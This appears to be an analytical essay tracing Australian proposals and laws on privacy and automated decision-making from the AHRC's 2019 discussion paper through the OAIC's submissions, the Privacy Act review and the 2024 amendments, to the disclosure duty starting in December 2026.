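In December 2019 the Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC) published the second consultation paper of its project, the *Discussion Paper* (2019). It set three goals for AI: people should comply with human rights law when they use it, minimise harm, and remain accountable for how they use it. Commissioner Santow's approach was closer to the OAIC's than the white paper might suggest. Sadler reported in *Edward Santow on AI and human rights* that Santow wanted better enforcement of existing laws as well as new rules where there were gaps.

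The AHRC also narrowed its definition of "AI-informed decision making". AI had to have materially assisted in making the decision, and the decision had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, a test borrowed from the GDPR. A bank's refusal of a home loan would probably count, but a film recommendation would not.

The paper contained 29 proposals, many of them about access to technology for people with disability. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020) sets out the wording of each. Six have a direct bearing on privacy or on the OAIC's role:

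- **Proposal 4:** a right to sue for serious invasion of privacy.
- **Proposal 5:** a legal duty to inform people when AI is materially used in a decision that significantly affects their rights.
- **Proposal 7:** a right to an explanation of an AI-informed decision, if the person would have been entitled to one had the decision not used AI.
- **Proposal 8:** no use of systems that cannot produce reasonable explanations where their decisions could infringe human rights.
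- **Proposal 11:** a legal moratorium on facial recognition in significant decisions, until Australia has a legal framework with strong human rights protections.
- **Proposal 19:** an independent AI Safety Commissioner.

The right to sue would have let people take privacy cases to court themselves instead of waiting for the OAIC to act. It could also have been used against people and small businesses not covered by the Act, unless Parliament included the Act's exemptions. The one-sentence proposal did not define a serious invasion. Litigation is also expensive, and many people harmed by an algorithm would not know enough to start a case.

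Proposal 5 would have helped with that last problem. A person may read a collection notice long before anyone makes a decision about them. The new duty would have required a lender to tell a rejected borrower that a model had played a material part in the decision, though it would not, by itself, have required the lender to explain why the model scored her badly.

Proposal 7 would have required more in an explanation but covered fewer people. It called for both a plain explanation and a technical one that an expert could test, with enough detail for the person to challenge the decision. However, it applied only where the person would have had a right to reasons anyway. Government agencies often have to give reasons for their decisions, while private companies usually do not, so a rejected borrower might have received nothing. The OAIC's August 2019 advice on explanations had no such condition,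 but it concerned standards rather than a legal right. Proposal 8 could have put pressure on private companies by keeping unexplainable systems out of decisions where human rights were at risk.

The moratorium would not have stopped someone using their face to unlock a phone. Because it applied to significant decisions, it might also not have covered a company that filmed and identified shoppers without making any important decision about them. The AHRC wanted the government to consult it and the OAIC on the legal framework that would end the moratorium.

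Liberty Victoria's *Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*, a joint response with four other civil liberties and digital rights groups, listed recommendations from earlier submissions that the AHRC had not addressed. One concerned Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about their communities. Privacy law does little to support this because it protects identifiable individuals, not groups. The PIAC's *Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (2020), from a Sydney legal centre that focused on disability and homelessness, called for a well-funded independent body to enforce regulation in place of industry self-regulation. It also warned that AI-informed decisions could breach the privacy of people sleeping rough.

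### The OAIC's submission of July 2020

The OAIC responded to the discussion paper on 6 July 2020. This account of its argument relies on the AHRC's final report, not the submission itself. In the report's biometrics chapter, Farthing and colleagues cited page 8 of the OAIC's submission as one of several that raised the growing risk of widescale or mass surveillance. Access Now, the Commonwealth Bank and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills also raised this risk, so the concern was not confined to privacy advocates.

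The citation lists the OAIC among those worried about surveillance, but it does not show whether the OAIC supported the moratorium, the right to sue, the duty to notify people about AI, or an AI Safety Commissioner.

### The final report

Santow sent the final report to the government on 1 March 2021, and Parliament received it later. The science magazine Cosmos counted 38 recommendations in it. On privacy, Farthing and colleagues concentrated on biometric technology, which uses physical characteristics such as faces or fingerprints to identify people or infer things about them.

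The submissions distinguished between two uses of facial recognition. One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares its owner's face with a stored image. One-to-many matching searches a database to find out who someone is. The second is more prone to error and more useful for surveillance. If police scan a crowd at a protest, a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. Better accuracy would fix that problem, but even an accurate system could discourage people from attending.

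Farthing and colleagues acknowledged that the limits on secondary use already covered biometric data. But they warned, much as the OAIC had in 2019, that consent can fail to protect people adequately, because a company that obtains it for vague purposes may be able to do things its customers never expected.

They recommended clearer and stronger laws on biometrics, with a moratorium on their use in high-risk decisions until those laws were in place. The discussion paper's moratorium had covered only facial recognition. Some companies had already acted. In June 2020, IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police without a national law. These decisions were voluntary, and Amazon's was temporary, so they didn't remove the case for legislation.

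For private-sector decisions more generally, Farthing and colleagues wanted companies to tell people when they used AI, and legislation to prohibit "black box" systems. They also wanted the government to encourage companies to give reasons for their decisions, and people to have a practical way to appeal a decision to a body that could review it.

The final report kept the AI Safety Commissioner as an independent statutory office. Its main functions would be to give expert guidance to government and business, build the capacity of existing regulators, and monitor trends in AI to advise lawmakers. It would not decide complaints or fine companies as part of these functions. The office would therefore have resembled the CDEI more than the strongest version of the RIO, and it largely avoided the overlap that the OAIC had opposed in 2019. The OAIC's advice may not have caused the change, since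 the white paper had always included an advisory body among its options.

The work of the OAIC and the AI Safety Commissioner could still have overlapped. Both could have published guidance on how companies should use personal information in AI systems, and companies would have needed to know which to follow if the two differed. Overlap was a harder problem for the proposed appeals against private-sector decisions, because the OAIC already handled complaints about personal information and a separate review body might have had to consider the same facts. The AI Safety Commissioner could have helped the OAIC's investigators understand a model, but the OAIC would still have needed enough investigators to take the case.

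## What became of the recommendations by December 2026

The AHRC's 2021 final report made the case to the government for new AI laws, but the legal changes that followed came mostly from a separate review of the whole Privacy Act, which the Attorney-General's Department had opened in October 2020. The OAIC made two long submissions to that review, turning its own tentative suggestions of 2019 into specific proposals for legislation.

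### The OAIC's submissions to the review

The first submission, the OAIC's *Privacy Act Review* (2020), dates from 11 December 2020. Digital Watch's *Australian DPA releases Privacy Act review* lists its four themes: compatibility with foreign privacy laws, better ways for people to manage their own privacy, more accountability for organisations, and a modern approach to regulation. Commissioner Falk still described the Act as well established and flexible, according to Technology Decisions' *OAIC calls for Privacy Act reform to build public trust* (2020). She had proposed no amendments in 2018, but she now wanted the Act to change.

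The OAIC's second submission, *Privacy Act Review* (2021), followed on 23 December 2021 and responded to the department's discussion paper of draft proposals. The OAIC mainly asked for a duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, even where a person had consented. It called this duty a "new keystone" of the Act. The OAIC thought it "unrealistic and unfair" to expect people to study every notice and protect themselves. This went further than its 2019 criticism of consent.

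The department had proposed that privacy policies disclose automated decisions. The OAIC asked for a meaningful explanation, both in the policy and in the notice people receive when an organisation collects their information. The explanation could cover the types of information the system uses, how it weights them, and how a person's rating relates to other information. The OAIC also asked the government to consider adding technical detail that would help people contest a decision, with exceptions for trade secrets if necessary. These protections would apply to decisions that AI only informed, if they had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

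The OAIC supported a category of "restricted practices" for high-risk activities, including automated decisions with significant effects, the sale of personal information, and the large-scale use of sensitive information or location data. Organisations would have to identify the privacy risks of these activities, take measures to reduce them, and have an independent auditor check both periodically. In 2019 the OAIC had asked the government only to consider compulsory impact assessments for certain high-risk projects, and the audits it supported then were voluntary.

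The OAIC wanted to ban some practices, including the commercial use of automated biometric identification and the scraping of personal information from online platforms, subject to public interest exceptions. Weeks earlier, the Commissioner had ruled that Clearview AI broke existing law by scraping images of Australians' faces from the web, so the OAIC was asking for a clearer rule against a practice it had already found unlawful in one case.

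The OAIC had earlier asked the government only to consider the European right to erasure. It now recommended a general right with 11 exceptions, including law enforcement, freedom of expression and research in the public interest. The right would extend to backups and to inferences about a person, unless the organisation had de-identified them. A customer could therefore ask a retailer to delete both her purchase records and its guess, based on them, that she was ill. In the submission, the OAIC did not explain how a developer should remove someone's information from a trained model.

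The OAIC also repeated its request for an express duty of privacy by design. It said less about certification, which it presented in its summary mainly as a way to protect data sent overseas. It recommended removing the exemptions for small businesses, employee records and political parties, which it had largely left out of its 2019 AI submissions.

### The review's report and the government's response

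The Attorney-General's Department published its final report in February 2023, with 116 proposals. In September 2023 the government agreed to 38 of them, agreed in principle to 68 and noted the other ten. Agreement in principle meant the government wanted more consultation and a closer look at the costs before it decided whether and how to legislate.

That distinction determined what happened to most of the OAIC's ideas. The government agreed in principle to the fair and reasonable test, compulsory PIAs for high-risk activities, a right to erasure and the removal of the small business exemption. It agreed outright to the proposals on automated decisions, including ones that would make organisations describe these decisions in their privacy policies and let people ask for meaningful information about how they are made.

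### The 2024 Act and the right to sue

The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 was the government's first round of reform. It received Royal Assent, the last step in becoming law, on 10 December 2024, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making*. The Act included the privacy policy disclosure but not the right to ask for meaningful information, even though the government had agreed to both.

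Some of the Act's other provisions address earlier recommendations. The Attorney-General can now direct the Commissioner to write an APP code where this is in the public interest, which makes it easier to create binding rules for a particular technology. The Act itself requires only one code, on children's online privacy. Under the Act, reasonable security steps include organisational as well as technical measures, much as the OAIC had told Data61 in 2019.

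The Commissioner gained two quicker ways to enforce the law. An infringement notice imposes a fine without a court case, and a compliance notice orders an organisation to fix a problem. Both powers took effect on 11 December 2024, according to Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), a law firm. The OAIC (2026) announced its first use of them on 3 December 2026.

People have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy since 10 June 2025. A plaintiff must show that the defendant intruded on their seclusion or misused information about them, and that a person in the plaintiff's position could reasonably have expected privacy. The invasion must be serious, and the defendant must have acted intentionally or recklessly. The court also weighs the plaintiff's privacy against competing public interests such as free expression. The plaintiff does not have to prove financial loss.

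This right can be used against individuals and small businesses that the Privacy Act does not cover, so it fills part of the gap left by the Act's exemptions. It is much less useful against a badly designed algorithm. If a lender carelessly lets a processing error into its credit model and the model rejects a good customer, carelessness is not enough for a claim, and a wrong score may not be an invasion of privacy at all. The OAIC had also supported a separate right to sue for breaches of the Privacy Act itself, which would have suited this customer better, but the 2024 Act did not include it.

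### Which automated decisions an organisation must disclose

The new disclosure duty starts on 10 December 2026. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation paper from May, sets out the text of the law and the points the OAIC found difficult. The duty, in APPs 1.7 to 1.9, applies when three conditions are met:

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
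- The decision could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on someone's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

"Computer program" covers ordinary software as well as AI, and whether the duty applies depends on the program's role in the decision. In the OAIC's example, a spreadsheet formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The duty applies if staff rely heavily on the score to choose whom to help first. It does not apply if the spreadsheet only works out a caller's age from a date of birth, because that is not a key factor in the decision.

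A decision may still fall under the duty even if a person approves it. In one of the OAIC's fictional cases, staff at an aged-care agency make the final decision on eligibility, but a chatbot summarises each applicant's profile and recommends an answer. The consultation paper left open whether the duty applied. The OAIC released its final guidance on 30 September 2026 (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that whether the duty applies depends on how far staff rely on the output, whether they can override it, and how closely the program is built into the process. The agency would probably have to disclose the chatbot under that test.

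Whether an effect is significant depends partly on the person. The final guidance, the OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, gives the hypothetical example of a rideshare company that uses a program that can suspend customers' accounts. A suspension is a nuisance for many customers, but someone may depend on the service to reach medical appointments or keep a job. Good effects count as well as bad ones, so a lender cannot disclose only the rejections. Refusing or failing to decide also counts as a decision.

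Pricing is harder to classify. The OAIC gave the example of a bookseller that charged a customer $100 for a book because he lived in a wealthy postcode, while his friend paid $35, and asked whether this had significantly affected the customer. The government's explanatory memorandum to the 2024 Act suggests that personalised prices can qualify when they affect access to significant goods or services. A book probably would not meet that test, though home insurance might.

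The duty falls on the organisation that arranges for the program to make or assist the decision. An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants must disclose it, so the employer has to find out what the supplier's software does. A developer that only hosts the tool for others does not have to disclose it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty covers decisions made after it begins, even if the organisation collected the information years earlier.

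The Privacy Act's exemptions still affect what employers must disclose. A small business that the Act doesn't cover has no duty to disclose its hiring software. A larger private employer must disclose software that screens applicants, but might argue that the employee records exemption covers a tool that recommends bonuses for current staff.

### What people will learn from the disclosure

The privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds of decisions they substantially help a person make. It does not have to include commercially confidential details.

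The lender from the earlier hypothetical example shows how little this may tell a customer. There are three things she might want to know:

- **Does the lender use software for decisions like mine?** Its policy could answer this in a sentence, by stating that software uses income, debts and repayment history to score loan applications. The new duty requires this much.
- **Did software affect my application?** The lender would have to tell her directly, perhaps in the letter refusing the loan. The new duty does not require this.
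- **Why did I get a low score?** The lender would have to explain that, for instance, three missed payments counted heavily against her. The new duty does not require this either.

The OAIC acknowledged that the duty gives people no right to be notified, to request information or to contest a decision, but it wanted organisations to write disclosures that would help people challenge decisions. The policy may do that indirectly. If the customer reads that repayment history affects scores, she may check her own records and have the wrongly recorded missed payments corrected. But the OAIC's own surveys had shown that most people do not read such policies.

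In OAIC research, 89% of Australians thought they should have the right to know when an organisation uses their personal information in an automated decision that could affect them. This expectation goes further than a general statement in a policy, because people cannot learn from such a statement when their information has been used this way.

Western Australia's privacy law requires more than the federal changes do. Since 1 July 2026, the bodies it regulates, mainly public agencies, have had to notify people of significant automated decisions. They must also explain how they use automation if asked, and let people request that a human step in. The federal changes created no general right to human review, as HopgoodGanim Lawyers points out.

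Organisations may also fail to disclose what they should. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Freedom of information law already required these agencies to publish information about how they operate. Only four disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Two more appeared to use it without disclosing it, and the OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 used it. Some of the 17 may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency may have authority to automate decisions without using it. The uncertainty is still a problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether an agency that discloses nothing is making automated decisions.

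The new duty at least carries a penalty. Johnson Winter Slattery notes that the OAIC can issue infringement and compliance notices to an organisation whose policy leaves out the required information.

### Generative AI and the 2019 reasoning

In October 2024, without waiting for new legislation, the OAIC published two guides on how the existing Act applied to generative AI. One was for developers who train models and the other was for organisations that use commercial AI products.

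The guide for developers kept the 2019 argument that training a model on information collected for another purpose is usually a secondary use. It gave more practical advice for uncertain cases, saying that a developer that cannot clearly show that people would reasonably expect the training should seek their consent, offer them a meaningful chance to opt out, or both. An opt-out is weaker than consent because it depends on people noticing the offer, but it would be easier for the lender with 200,000 past customers to arrange.

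The guide also dealt at length with scraped data, which the 2019 submissions had barely covered. The OAIC warned that developers cannot assume they may train on personal information just because it is public. Photographs and posts may contain sensitive information, and a developer that scrapes millions of pages has no practical way to ask everyone who appears in them for consent.

The guide for users applied collection by creation to the output of chatbots and image generators, including false statements about real people. It also advised organisations, as a matter of best practice, not to enter personal information into publicly available chatbots. The underlying law had changed very little since 2019, so most of what was new came from applying it to different products.

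### Guardrails, the AI Safety Institute and further reform

In September 2024, the federal industry department published a paper proposing broader AI rules, with ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. Developers and users would have had to test systems, keep records and allow for human oversight. Two guardrails would have filled gaps in the privacy reforms by requiring organisations to tell people about AI-enabled decisions and give those affected a way to challenge them.

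In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, with changes where necessary. This was close to the approach the OAIC had recommended in 2019. However, the OAIC had made that recommendation on the condition that Parliament would strengthen existing law, and many of the changes it wanted to the Privacy Act were still only agreed in principle.

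In November 2025 the government also announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, to begin work in early 2026. It was to test advanced AI systems, share technical knowledge and advise government and regulators, but not regulate. This role resembles that of the British centre the OAIC had cited as a model. The government planned to house the institute in the industry department, whereas the AHRC had wanted an independent office created by statute.

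The Attorney-General's Department consulted between November 2024 and January 2025 on a separate reform covering automated decisions by government agencies. The OAIC strongly supported a consistent legal framework in *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*. On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. OPAX, a site that tracks Parliament, summarises it in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) as requiring federal bodies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable. It would not apply to banks, private employers or other companies, and a bill from an independent has little chance of passing without government support.

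### Outcomes and the OAIC's influence

The table compares the OAIC's main requests with the position in early December 2026.

| Safeguard | What the OAIC asked for | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of automated decisions | A right to know (2019), then explanations in policies and collection notices (2021) | A general disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December 2026 | Notice to the person affected, and an explanation of the decision |
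| Compulsory impact assessments | Study of compulsory assessments for certain high-risk projects (2019), then risk controls and independent audits (2021) | A duty on federal agencies, and advice to companies | A general duty on companies |
| Erasure | Study of the European right (2019), then a general right with exceptions (2021) | A duty to destroy or de-identify information no longer needed | A general right to have information erased on request |
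| Privacy by design | An express duty | A duty to take reasonable steps to set up systems that comply with the APPs | An express duty to build privacy in from the design stage |
| Certification | A scheme for third-party audit or certification | A power to recognise foreign privacy schemes for overseas transfers | A domestic scheme under the Privacy Act |
| Non-regulatory expert body | A centre for research, coordination and advice to regulators | The AI Safety Institute | Independence guaranteed by statute |

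The OAIC did not necessarily cause the partial successes, since some of the ideas it supported were already on the government's agenda. The review's terms of reference, which appear in the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper*, included erasure, certification and a right to sue before the OAIC made its first submission to the review. The Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended a right to sue in 2014.

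The department proposed the privacy policy disclosure on automated decisions before the OAIC commented on it in December 2021. The OAIC also asked for a meaningful explanation and its inclusion in collection notices, but Parliament adopted neither. The 2023 report moved towards the OAIC's view by proposing that people could ask for information about how organisations make these decisions, but the AHRC had also wanted explanations. The 2024 Act did not include the report's proposal.

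The OAIC has had a clearer effect on how organisations will read the new duty. In its May consultation paper, it suggested several ways to judge whether a program substantially contributes to a human decision, including reliance on the output, the ability to override it and its place in the workflow. All three reappeared in the September guidance, which the OAIC could issue under its own power without persuading anyone else. But the guidance does not bind the courts. In 2021 the OAIC had asked for a law requiring organisations to have regard to its guidelines, and the 2024 Act did not include that either.
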